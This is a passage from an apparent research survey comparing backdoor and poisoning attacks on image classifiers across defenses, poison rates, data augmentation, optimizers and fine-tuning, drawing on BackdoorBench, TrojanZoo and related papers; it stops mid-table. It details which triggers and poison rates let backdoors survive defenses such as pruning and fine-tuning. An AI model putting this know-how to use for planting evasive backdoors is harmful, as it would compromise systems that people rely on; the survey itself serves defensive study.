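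Against SIG, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% poison rate and 466 at 10%. The pruned network still grouped the triggered images together at 5%, but no longer did at 10%. Wu and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.2 at both rates, and their later tests show that ANP's results depend heavily on this setting. Pruning more neurons at 5% might have removed SIG there too.

Wu and colleagues' general explanation is that a higher poison rate makes the difference between poisoned and clean data more pronounced, which the defender can exploit.

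### Are clean-label attacks a special case?

A rival explanation, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss, is that at a 10% poison rate LC and SIG leave no unaltered airplane in the CIFAR-10 training set. That may be why accuracy on the fine-tuning images drops. This is an inference, but if it is right, fine-tuning would teach the network what ordinary airplanes look like, and would mainly change how it handles the class that the backdoor depends on.

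The lack of clean airplane images could also explain the ABL result. When every airplane image carries the trigger, the network can learn the class from the trigger alone, and those images would quickly reach a low training error.

If this were the full explanation, dirty-label attacks should not show the same drop, because they leave most clean images of the target class in the data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) report results that test this prediction. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC, at poison rates from 0.5% to 20% (10% for LC). They then tried two simple defenses, ordinary fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the network's last layer.

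Both defenses removed the three dirty-label attacks at poison rates of 10% and above and mostly failed at 5% and below. SSBA at 0.5% was an exception, but its ASR was only 50% before any defense. The drop therefore also occurs when the network was trained on thousands of clean airplane images.

The linear probing result also supports the idea that more poison makes triggered images easier to separate from real airplanes. The last layer can only reweight the features it receives from the rest of the network. Retraining that layer brought ASR below 5% at high poison rates, so the features of triggered images must already have differed from those of real airplanes. When Min and colleagues mapped the features for Blended, the triggered images formed a separate group at a 10% poison rate but were mixed in with the target class at 1%.

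They then tested whether the mixing causes the failure at low rates. They reset the last layer to random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on clean images, which forces the features to change. At poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, the average ASR was 15%, compared with 91% for linear probing, and clean accuracy was about 2.5 points lower.

The clean-label limit may still affect where the drop begins. Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning and linear probing remove LC at a 5% poison rate, but remove the dirty-label attacks only at 10%. These thresholds are closer when poison is counted as a share of the images labeled "airplane", the target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts it this way for clean-label attacks. At 5%, LC puts the trigger on half of the images in that class, while a dirty-label attack makes up a third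 of them at 5% and half at 10%. A single threshold somewhat below half would fit all four attacks.

The evidence for LC at 5% is weak, though. In Min and colleagues' main results, fine-tuning the whole network after resetting its last layer leaves LC with an ASR of 60% at that rate.

The same results include stronger evidence against the rival explanation. After ANP, LC keeps an ASR of 98.2% at a poison rate of 0.5% but only 4.2% at 1%, where nine in ten airplanes are still unaltered.

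### More poison does not always help the defender

At very low poison rates, adding more poison can help the attacker even against defenses that benefit from it at higher rates. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) places BadNets triggers on specially selected CIFAR-10 images. It reports that raising the poison rate from 0.1% to 1% increases ASR from 27.4% to 34.8% after ABL and from 23.7% to 30.6% after NC.

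Above a 10% poison rate, whether more poison weakens the attack depends on the defense. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) compares BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 10% and 20%. Without a defense, ASR is about 100% at both rates. At the higher rate, ASR after fine-tuning falls slightly, from 9.7% to 6.8%, but ASR after fine-pruning rises from 32.4% to 89.6%.

In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues list six defenses after which ASR mostly keeps rising with the poison rate. Five of them involve filtering the training images:

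- Activation clustering (AC) divides each class into two groups according to the network's internal features and treats the smaller group as poisoned.
- Spectral signatures (SS) looks for images whose features are statistically unusual for their class.
- D-BR and D-ST look for images whose features change a lot when the defender transforms the picture. D-BR repairs a network that is already backdoored, and D-ST trains a new one.
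- DBD, which first trains without labels, picks out suspicious images by their training error.

Wu and colleagues suggest that these filters miss more poisoned images when the poison rate is higher. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 it misses 50 at a 1% poison rate and 500 at 10%. Without a defense, 500 poisoned images are enough for BadNets and SSBA to work fairly well on a PreAct-ResNet18, but not for WaNet. At a 10% poison rate, the filter could therefore stop WaNet but not BadNets or SSBA.

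ABL also filters images, but it needs only a small sample to unlearn, and that sample can miss most of the poisoned images as long as it contains few clean ones. In contrast, a higher poison rate can make AC less effective. At a 10% rate, a dirty-label attack has as many poisoned images as there are real airplanes, so the poisoned group is no longer the smaller one, and a defender who discards the smaller group might throw away the real airplanes.

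The sixth defense, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), works on the network instead of the data. It removes channels (groups of neurons) whose output can change sharply after a small change in the input. Wu and colleagues think more poison spreads the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to remove without damaging clean accuracy. But they also say ANP succeeds at a higher poison rate because it prunes more neurons. These explanations imply opposite effects of poison rate on pruning, and no experiment in BackdoorBench shows why one should apply to ANP and the other to CLP.

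The rise under CLP may not be general either. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), which introduced the defense, found that the poison rate made little difference except for a clean-label attack. That attack survived best at a poison rate of 1%, with an ASR of at most about 10%.

### The order of the attacks after a defense

Min and colleagues tested six attacks against several defenses on CIFAR-10, using the same network throughout. The table gives the ASRs in percent for two of the defenses. FT+SAM fine-tunes the network towards weights that can change slightly without much harm to its performance. I-BAU searches for image changes that mislead the network and trains it to ignore them.

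| Attack | No defense, 0.5% poison | No defense, 5% | FT+SAM, 0.5% | FT+SAM, 5% | I-BAU, 0.5% | I-BAU, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| LC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 19.3 | 81.9 | 42.3 |
| SIG | 93.8 | 99.4 | 61.9 | 2.0 | 37.8 | 85.0 |
| Blended | 92.5 | 99.8 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 15.7 | 43.5 |
| SSBA | 50.2 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| WaNet | 16.6 | 96.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

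Without a defense, less than four percentage points separate the six attacks at a 5% poison rate. After the I-BAU defense, SIG is at 85.0% and WaNet at 1.2%, so most of the ranking at this poison rate comes from the defense.

The poison rate also changes the attack ranking more after a defense. Without a defense, only Blended and SIG swap places between poison rates of 0.5% and 5%. Kendall's tau between the rankings at those two rates is 0.60 after I-BAU and 0.33 after FT+SAM.

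Part of that low agreement comes from BadNets and Blended reversing order. After FT+SAM, BadNets' ASR is 14 points higher than Blended's at a 0.5% poison rate but 38 points lower at 5%. Between those rates, BadNets loses 40 points and Blended gains more than 11, although Blended's ASR first falls to 14.6% at 1%. More poison also nearly eliminates SIG after FT+SAM but moves it to first place after I-BAU.

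Attacks cannot be ranked when a defense reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero for all of them. *Mellivora Capensis* reports an ASR of 0.00% for all seven attacks it tests, at every poison rate.

### Which attacks are hardest to remove?

BackdoorBench summarizes each combination of attack and defense with the defense effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

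The falls in ASR and clean accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1, and an increase counts as a fall of zero. A defense that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. One that lowers ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% has a DER of (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.94. A low DER is good for the attacker.

Wu and colleagues calculated DER on four datasets, using a PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poison rate. Most defenses have a high DER against BadNets and so remove it easily. Blended also dates from 2017, but most defenses have a low DER against it on all four datasets, so an attack's age is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

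DER is a flawed measure of attacks because an attack that barely worked before the defense leaves little ASR to remove. In the results of Min and colleagues, FT+SAM lowers WaNet's ASR from 16.6% to 0.7% at a poison rate of 0.5%, for a DER of 0.58. It lowers Blended's ASR from 99.8% to 40.8% at a poison rate of 5%, for a DER of 0.78. By DER alone, WaNet seems to resist the defense better, although it almost never works after the defense, while Blended still works on about two in five images.

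This flaw can't explain Blended's low DER on CIFAR-10, because its undefended ASR there is above 99%. Min and colleagues also found Blended harder to remove than BadNets on two other datasets. At a 5% poison rate on GTSRB, FT+SAM leaves Blended with an ASR of 41.9% and BadNets with 0%. On Tiny ImageNet with a Swin transformer, it leaves Blended with 91.4% and BadNets with 81.9%.

BadNets is not easy to remove in every setting, given its ASR of 81.9%. SSBA, which had an ASR of 99.3% in the same setting, drops to 0.02%. The network changed along with the dataset, so either could be responsible. Blended's resistance also depends on the network, since fine-tuning removed most of its effect on MobileNetV3 in BackdoorBench.

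### A wider test in 2025

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a second systematization, *The Last Line of Defense*, this time about how researchers evaluate defenses. They reviewed 183 defense papers and ran about 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. The experiments used four networks and poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as clean training. All defenses were run with their default settings.

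Two of the five attacks are new here. AdvDoor is a dirty-label attack that uses one image-wide disturbance, designed to mislead networks, as its trigger. Narcissus is a clean-label attack from 2023. These are the average ASRs in percent on a ResNet-18 without a defense:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 51.2 | 84.7 |
| WaNet | 56.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
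| AdvDoor | 5.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 0.1 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

AdvDoor ranks first on CIFAR-100 and fails on the other two datasets. Narcissus fails on the same two, but on ImageNet the clean-label limit left it with far less poison than the other attacks. That limit doesn't apply to AdvDoor, and Abad and colleagues don't explain its failures.

Defenses change how attacks rank on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB (in which the defender plants their own backdoor) reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of attacks with simple local triggers to 1% or less. Narcissus evades many of the defenses, and two that do suppress it, AIBD and Metasift, also reduce clean accuracy to below 10%. On MNIST, NAD and PDB leave BadNets, Blended and WaNet with an ASR of about 10% to 18%, so the choice among the three attacks hardly matters.

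Abad and colleagues conclude that defenses generally become less robust as the poison rate rises, but their averages on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. The table shows ASR in percent after five defenses, averaged over attacks and networks. Trap and Replace (TR) steers the backdoor into one part of the network, which the defender then replaces.

| Defense | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
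| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| TR | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |

The steady rise after spectral signatures matches BackdoorBench. NAD and PDB seem to repeat the other pattern, rising up to a 1% poison rate and then falling at a 5% poison rate, but the averages probably don't include the same attacks at every rate. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so it is missing at the higher rates.

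The absence of one attack that resists the defense could explain the whole drop in the average. Suppose NAD left Narcissus at 80% and the other four attacks at an average of 21.5%. The average of all five would be 33.2%, and excluding Narcissus would lower it to 21.5% without any attack becoming weaker.

TR's average drops from 26.7% to 18.1% between poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, where Narcissus is still included. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times at a 0.5% rate, ASR fluctuated strongly after more than half of the defenses, so a nine-point change in an average may also be unreliable.

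On ImageNet, the increase in ASR with poison rate after ABL may not be an effect of the poison. Average ASR rises from 0% at a 1% poison rate to 33.3% at 5% and 100% at 20%, but clean accuracy is about 0.1% at all three rates, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that gives every picture the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% if it isn't.

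## How do augmentation and the optimizer change the ranking?

Data augmentation can reverse the ranking of two backdoor attacks, and in the clearest test it also nearly eliminated both. The victim augments the training images by randomly altering them each time they are used, usually by mirroring them and cropping them slightly off-center. There is much less evidence on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, and most of it comes from poisoning attacks without a trigger. There seem to be no controlled tests of how the learning rate, batch size, weight decay or number of epochs affects the ranking of backdoor attacks on image classifiers.

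### Changing one thing at a time

After reproducing the four original experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one part of each setup at a time and measured the success rate again. They ran 100 trials per experiment. For each trial, they randomly picked the target image, the class to poison, the images to poison within that class, and one of ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. The original papers used far fewer trials. The hidden trigger backdoor paper, for example, reports only ten on CIFAR-10 with random pairs of classes.

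In one of these experiments they added random crops, horizontal flips and normalization, which rescales the pixel values. They used SGD (stochastic gradient descent) for all four attacks and also tried Adam, another common optimizer, for the two without a trigger. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | Original setup | Augmentation, Adam | Augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | not tested | 1 |
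| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69 | not tested | 11 |
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 92 | 42 | 51 |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 88 | 37 | 12 |

(The main text gives 19.09% for convex polytope with SGD, which is not a possible result from 100 trials. The appendix gives 12% and a fall of 76 points, which agree with each other.)

The clean-label backdoor leads the hidden trigger backdoor by 17 points in the original setups but trails it by 10 with augmentation. There it succeeds in 1 of 100 trials and the hidden trigger backdoor succeeds in 11, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. No other pair of the four attacks switches order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.67, although convex polytope and the hidden trigger backdoor are practically tied with augmentation.

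The original setups differ in many other ways, so neither order is a fair ranking. But those differences were the same before and after the reversal, so they can't explain it by themselves.

The test isolates the effect of augmentation best for the hidden trigger backdoor, because the original setup already used normalization and SGD and only augmentation was new. For the clean-label backdoor, normalization was also new, but it probably mattered little. Normalization alone changed the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by only 0.05 points, while adding augmentation then raised it by almost eight.

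The 1% result doesn't mean that augmentation defeats every attack of this type. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the inventors of the clean-label backdoor tested it with augmentation. The version that Schwarzschild and colleagues used is also quite weak, because it poisons 500 images and limits how much any pixel can change, which makes the patch in the training images faint. In BackdoorBench, LC has an ASR of 99.5% on a PreAct-ResNet18 with 2,500 poisoned images and a plainly visible patch.

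Other changes to the setup affected the two backdoor attacks very differently:

| Change to the original setup | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation and normalization | 1 | 11 |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned images | 10 | 59 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 80 | 18 |
| 5 by 5 patch | 97 | 33 |

Augmentation costs both attacks more than any other change in the table. The order also reverses when the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The clean-label backdoor originally had a limit of 16, and it loses 76 points. (The paper gives the hidden trigger backdoor's original limit as 16 in one place and 8 in another, so its 10-point loss is harder to interpret.)

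Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark that used SGD, augmentation, the limit of 8 and a 5 by 5 patch for both attacks. When the victim trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch with 500 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 0% to 2% of trials and the hidden trigger backdoor in 0% to 4%, depending on the network. A network without a backdoor also occasionally makes mistakes that would count as successes, so these results don't rank the two attacks. Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack without a trigger, succeeded in 45% of trials on the ResNet-18, so some attacks can succeed on this benchmark.

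### SGD or Adam?

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their results support this only for convex polytope, whose success rate is 25 points lower with SGD when both optimizers are used with augmentation. Feature collision's success rate is 9 points higher with SGD, a difference within the margin of error. They don't report results for either attack using SGD without augmentation, so their results don't show that the optimizer caused the full drop from the original setup.

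The switch from Adam to SGD changed the learning rate too. For feature collision's AlexNet, the listed recipe with Adam starts at a learning rate of 0.001 and halves it every 32 epochs, while the one with SGD starts at 0.01 and divides it by ten twice. Some such change is unavoidable, because the two optimizers work best at different learning rates. The test therefore compares two complete recipes. (For convex polytope it is even less clear what changed, because the paper's list of networks contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam.)

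The experiment also changed the optimizer only in pretraining, before the network saw any poisoned images. It shows how easily an attacker can poison a network that someone else pretrained with SGD or Adam, but not which optimizer makes a network learn a trigger faster.

Both backdoor attacks used SGD from the start, so this work does not compare SGD with Adam for backdoors. The results could plausibly differ, because Adam takes relatively large steps for weights that rarely receive a strong gradient, which might help a network learn a trigger that appears in very few images. This could matter most at low poison rates, where the attacks differ most, but it remains a guess.

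### What a random crop does to the trigger

The usual random crop for CIFAR-10 adds a border of four pixels to each side of the picture and then cuts out a 32 by 32 window at a random position. The window has 9 possible positions in each direction, or 81 in total. For a 3 by 3 patch in the bottom right corner, they work out as follows:

- 25 positions keep the whole patch.
- 24 cut off part of it.
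- 32 remove it completely.

The patch is missing about 40% of the time. Only one of the 81 crop positions leaves it where it was, and the horizontal flip then moves it to the left side half the time. At test time the attacker puts the patch in the bottom right corner, so the network has to recognize it there after seeing it in many places during training.

A larger patch survives cropping better. If an 8 by 8 patch is placed in the same corner, at least a 4 by 4 piece of it always remains. A trigger that covers the whole picture does better still, because even the most extreme crop keeps 28 of the 32 rows and columns, or 77% of the picture. SIG's stripes are also still stripes after a shift or a flip, and convolutional networks can detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture.

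Crops and flips should therefore favor Blended and SIG over BadNets, but none of the experiments above tests this, because both of Schwarzschild and colleagues' backdoor attacks use patches. Rotating or resizing a picture might have a different effect, because it blurs fine detail, which could harm SSBA's faint noise more than a solid white square.

Losing the patch also affects dirty-label and clean-label attacks differently. If a crop removes the patch from a frog labeled "airplane", the network trains on a mislabeled frog with nothing in the image to explain the label. If the crop removes it from an airplane, the network trains on a correctly labeled, perhaps slightly distorted airplane, which helps it learn what airplanes look like. This could be part of why augmentation hurts the clean-label backdoor so much.

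Cutting off the patch can't explain the hidden trigger backdoor's drop, because that attack's poisoned images contain no visible patch. Instead, small pixel changes give them internal features in a pretrained network that resemble those of patched images. Schwarzschild and colleagues added the augmentation to the pretraining, which presumably made the features less sensitive to small pixel changes and therefore harder to imitate. The experiment doesn't show whether this caused the drop.

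### Which images the network learns first

Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) tracked the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, separately for poisoned and clean images in a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets, Blended and SIG attacks. The loss usually fell much faster on the poisoned images, and the difference grew with the poison rate and trigger strength.

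They attribute this to the network learning the simplest rules first. "Faint stripes mean airplane" is a single rule that fits every poisoned image, while recognizing a real airplane takes many features that vary from picture to picture.

BadNets is the exception, because the network sometimes learned its images more slowly than clean ones. Wu and colleagues think the BadNets patch is too small to withstand augmentation, but they did not check this by training the network without augmentation.

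If they are right, the loss may fall slowly because cropping removes the patch from about 40% of the poisoned images in each epoch, and not because the network learns the trigger slowly. A network that had learned the attacker's rule perfectly would still classify those images as frogs or trucks, and each would count as an error in the training loss. The network could fit them only by memorizing the individual images, which takes much longer.

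ASR doesn't include errors on images with a missing or incomplete patch, because the test images always carry the complete patch. Measuring ASR after every epoch would show when the network learns the trigger. The loss curves also depend on how well the network memorizes mislabeled images, so they are a poor basis for ranking BadNets against Blended by learning speed.

### Did BackdoorBench use augmentation?

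The explanation that cropping and mirroring slowed down BadNets conflicts with the 2022 edition, in which Wu and colleagues say they trained without augmentation. The 2024 edition also describes the training as basic.

Several details, including its clean accuracy, suggest that BackdoorBench did augment its CIFAR-10 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 87.1% accuracy without augmentation and 95.0% with it. BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative, reached 93.9% in 2022 and 93.7% in 2024, much closer to the figure with augmentation, although other differences in training could account for some of the gap.

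The experiment with BadNets patches in different corners is more informative. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right but not at the bottom. Horizontal flips would explain this, because they move a patch from left to right but never from top to bottom. Wu and colleagues relate the response to the distance between the training and test positions, but distance alone doesn't explain why the network responded to the patch in the top right and not the bottom left, since both corners of a square image are equally far from the top left.

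This pattern may be absent on CIFAR-100 because the suite mirrored only the CIFAR-10 images. If so, the difference between the two datasets could come from the training recipe rather than the images.

The software's documentation is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. In BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset*, the code inserts the trigger into the original image and saves the result. It then has separate settings for transforming training and test images, which suggests the two are treated differently. The example doesn't list the transformations, but because they come after the trigger is inserted, any crop or flip during training would also affect the trigger.

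The CIFAR-10 networks were probably trained with crops and flips, and the sentence in the 2022 paper may refer only to stronger augmentation. If so, a lack of augmentation would no longer help explain the low clean accuracy of networks such as EfficientNet-B3.

Augmentation might also help explain why BadNets does worse in BackdoorBench than in the experiments by Min and colleagues. But the patches may differ in size or contrast, so testing the effect of cropping would require training BackdoorBench's network with and without crops.

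### Can augmentation help the attacker?

The results with patches in different corners suggest one way that augmentation can change the ranking. If flips are the reason for these results, the victim's training taught the network to respond to the mirrored trigger, which gave the attacker a second working position without poisoning more images.

Augmentation may also make a network rely more on the trigger. A network can fit a mislabeled frog without using the white square by memorizing that picture, but this is harder when augmentation changes the picture from epoch to epoch. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, an AlexNet trained with Adam fitted 99.99% of its training images without augmentation and 90.35% with it. Augmentation raised its test accuracy from about 74% to 82%.

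If augmentation makes individual images harder to memorize, a rule that works for all the poisoned images becomes more useful. This could help Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image and so survives cropping. Augmentation could still hurt BadNets, because cropping removes its small patch from some images, and that loss might outweigh the advantage. No experiment here separates the two effects.

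### Mixing images together

Some augmentations combine pictures. Mixup averages two pictures and their labels, so an equal mix of an airplane and a frog is labeled half airplane and half frog. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label by area. If a rectangle from the frog picture covers 30% of the airplane picture, the label is 30% frog and 70% airplane.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, tested both as defenses. The simplest of their backdoor attacks puts a random 4 by 4 patch on images of the target class and leaves the labels alone. They used a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over 20 runs, each with a different pair of target class and victim class. They also tested the clean-label and hidden trigger backdoors, with 20 trials each. These are the success rates in percent:

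| Attack | Neither | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on 10% of the target class | 45.6 | 23.9 | 7.0 |
| Patch on the whole target class | 98.3 | 99.8 | 14.1 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 60 | 20 | 10 |

The clean-label backdoor leads the hidden trigger backdoor by 5 points in every column, and both lose 40 points with mixup and 50 with CutMix. With 20 trials, 5 points is one success, so the two attacks are practically tied. These results don't show the reversal that Schwarzschild and colleagues found with crops and flips, but they are too imprecise to contradict it.

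The difference between augmentations is clearer with the simple patch. When every image of the target class carries the patch, mixup has no effect on the success rate, while CutMix reduces it by 84 points. Mixup makes the patch fainter, but the patch is still there whenever part of the label is "airplane", so the network can still use it as a sign of the target class.

CutMix breaks the connection between the patch and the "airplane" label. A pasted rectangle may cover the patch and leave most of the airplane visible, so the network has to recognize the airplane itself. The rectangle may also carry the patch into a picture that is mostly frog and labeled mostly "frog." CutMix might do less against Blended or SIG, whose triggers spread over the whole picture, because every piece of the airplane would include a piece of the trigger, but Borgnia and colleagues' backdoor tests cover only patches.

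Clean accuracy also depends on the form of mixing. It falls from 94.3% when the patch is on a tenth of the target class's images to 85.0% when it is on all of them. CutMix brings it back to 94.2%, while mixup leaves it at 85.3%. Borgnia and colleagues explain that accuracy falls when every image is patched because the network no longer learns what the class looks like. This supports the similar explanation for the lower accuracy of BackdoorBench's LC networks at a 10% poison rate.

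The two attacks without a trigger, feature collision and convex polytope, change order depending on the augmentation. With crops, flips and SGD, feature collision succeeds in 51% of Schwarzschild and colleagues' trials and convex polytope in 12%. With mixup, Borgnia and colleagues report 5% for feature collision and 70% for convex polytope. They suggest that convex polytope still works because its poisoned images surround the target together, while feature collision makes each poisoned image independently. The two studies differ in other ways too, so augmentation may not explain the whole reversal.

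An attacker who expects a particular augmentation can prepare for it. Mixing four images at a time reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker accounted for the mixing. Rankings under augmentation are usually based on attacks without such adjustments, so they don't show whether a low-ranked attack could easily be adapted.

### Adding noise

The victim can also add random noise to the training images. Borgnia and colleagues combine this with mixup in a method they call DP-InstaHide, which comes with a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in at most one image, and a random procedure M that turns a dataset into noisy, mixed training data. The guarantee is that for every set of possible results U:

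P[M(D) is in U] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in U] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one training image hardly changes the probability of any training result, including a network with a backdoor. Borgnia and colleagues prove that mixing k images before adding noise makes ε at least k times smaller than it is with the same noise alone.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker poisons more images. The factor is e^ε for one image and e^(500ε) for 500, so if ε is 0.01, it grows from about 1.01 to about 148. The bound depends on the number of poisoned images and not on their triggers, so it is the same for BadNets and Blended and can't be used to predict which attack noise would weaken more.

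### Learning rate, batch size and training length

The original experiments for the four attacks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study used very different learning rates. Feature collision's victim was fine-tuned for 20 epochs with Adam at about 0.000016. (The paper prints 0.00015625, but the formula beside it, 0.001 × 0.5^6, gives a tenth of that.) Convex polytope's victim was fine-tuned for 10 epochs with Adam at 0.1. The clean-label backdoor's victim was trained from scratch for 100 epochs with SGD, starting at 0.1. The hidden trigger backdoor's victim had only its last layer retrained, for 20 epochs with SGD, starting at 0.5. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not vary these settings one at a time, and they kept the batch size at 128 and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at 0.0002, so their results don't show how any of these choices affects the ranking.

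BackdoorBench doesn't fill the gap, because its main comparisons use one basic recipe for each network.

The effect of batch size is hard to predict from first principles. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 100 epochs, the network trains on a poisoned image 50,000 times whatever the batch size. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 gives each image four times the weight within its batch and roughly quadruples the number of updates per epoch, from 391 to 1,563. Both changes affect clean images as much as poisoned ones, so any advantage for the attacker would have to come from how the updates interact, which could differ between triggers.

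Training length is the most likely of these settings to change the ranking, because networks learn some triggers sooner than others. In the loss curves, networks learn strong Blended and SIG triggers at high poison rates well before they learn the clean images. A victim who stopped training early might already have a working backdoor from either attack. Networks learn more slowly when the trigger is fainter or the poison rate is lower, so those attacks should gain more from extra epochs. Reporting ASR after 10, 50 and 100 epochs would be an easy way to test this.

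The victim's recipe matters less when the attacker controls the training. WaNet and Input-aware normally come with their own training procedures, so comparing them with BadNets may also mean comparing two recipes. Giving every attack the same recipe removes that difference, but it also limits what an attacker who controls the training can do. This may have happened to BppAttack in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

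## Which attacks survive fine-tuning and transfer to a new task?

In TrojanZoo, LB and IMC survive fine-tuning almost intact if the victim fine-tunes on the dataset the attacker used. When the victim moves to a different dataset, both fail, and BadNets does best of the five attacks tested. The ranking can change again when the pretrained network is clean and the attacker can only poison the fine-tuning data.

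Developers often download a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Such a network consists of a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier, which turns the features into a class. In partial tuning, the victim trains a new classifier and leaves the feature extractor alone. In full tuning, the victim trains both. If the download contains a backdoor, partial tuning leaves it in the extractor, while full tuning may overwrite it by accident. (Fine-tuning as a defense does the same thing on purpose.)

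### Fine-tuning on the same dataset

Pang and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10, evidently with the faint 3 by 3 trigger. The attacker didn't know how the victim would tune the network. These are the ASRs in percent:

| Attack | No tuning | Partial tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| IMC | 100.0 | 99.9 | 88.7 |
| TNN | 91.5 | 89.6 | 27.1 |
| RB | 79.2 | 77.0 | 12.4 |
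| BadNets | 72.4 | 72.3 | 30.4 |

No attack loses more than 2.2 points under partial tuning. Under full tuning, TNN and RB each lose over 64 points and BadNets loses 42, so BadNets rises from last place to third. TNN stays ahead of RB. Kendall's tau, adjusted for the tie at the top, is 0.53.

Each figure comes from ten networks and 100 triggered pictures per network, so BadNets' final lead of 3.3 points over TNN could be chance. It is safer to say that TNN loses its 19-point advantage and that RB's backdoor is practically gone. Full tuning also creates a gap between LB and IMC, which otherwise tie.

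BadNets overtakes RB only if RB really started at 79.2%, and not at the 52.1% it scored in the comparison of datasets. The higher figure recurs in three other TrojanZoo experiments, and neither of the obvious explanations works:

- A larger patch helps RB a lot, but one of the experiments with the higher figure uses a trigger of nine pixels, the same size as before.
- RB drops to 46.2% when the attacker mixes triggered pictures into the whole dataset at random instead of adding some to every batch. But BadNets drops too, to 59.3%, and its figure is 72.4% in both comparisons.

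RB picks its reflection from a pool of candidate pictures, so a different pick might be enough to explain the gap.

Changing the type of classifier affects the attacks less than full tuning does. Pang and colleagues tried four other classifiers, including a support vector machine and a random forest. LB and IMC stayed at 99.8% or higher with all four. RB lost up to 18 points, and BadNets slightly outperformed it with the support vector machine and the random forest.

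Their explanation for these small effects starts from the shift in features that an attack has to produce:

Δ_f = average features of the target class − average features of the original class

If the classifier's output changes in proportion to this shift, a trigger that moves the features far enough changes the prediction, whichever classifier the victim chose. Most classifiers placed on top of a feature extractor are simple enough for this to be roughly true.

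### Why LB persists

BadNets trains the network on the final answer, so the attack succeeds as soon as "airplane" gets the highest score. LB trains on the features instead. It minimizes

distance between f(x + trigger) and φ

where f is the feature extractor and φ is the point with the smallest average distance to the features of real airplanes. If the distance is squared, φ is simply their average. A frog with the trigger therefore gets the features of a typical airplane, and any classifier that recognizes airplanes will mislabel it. That accounts for the 100% after partial tuning.

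Full tuning changes the features, so LB needs some margin for error. It probably has one, because its triggered pictures sit in the middle of the airplane group, away from its border. Training on clean pictures also does nothing in particular to move them out.

Training on features in this way can't be the only way for an attack to survive, because IMC keeps 88.7% without it. Pang and colleagues point out that LB and IMC optimize over all the neurons, while TNN builds its trigger around a few selected ones (two by default). They use this difference to explain why LB and IMC lose less than 28 points under fine-pruning, while TNN loses more than 86. It may also matter in full tuning, since retraining could disable TNN by changing just those two neurons.

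LB and IMC also started with higher success rates. With an opaque trigger, four of the five attacks reach 100% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning, so repeating the experiment with that trigger would be a fairer test of persistence.

### Moving to a new dataset

Pang and colleagues also planted backdoors in networks trained on their ten-class ImageNet subset and transferred them to CIFAR-10, this time with an opaque 3 by 3 trigger:

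| Attack | ASR on the ImageNet subset | ASR after transfer to CIFAR-10 |
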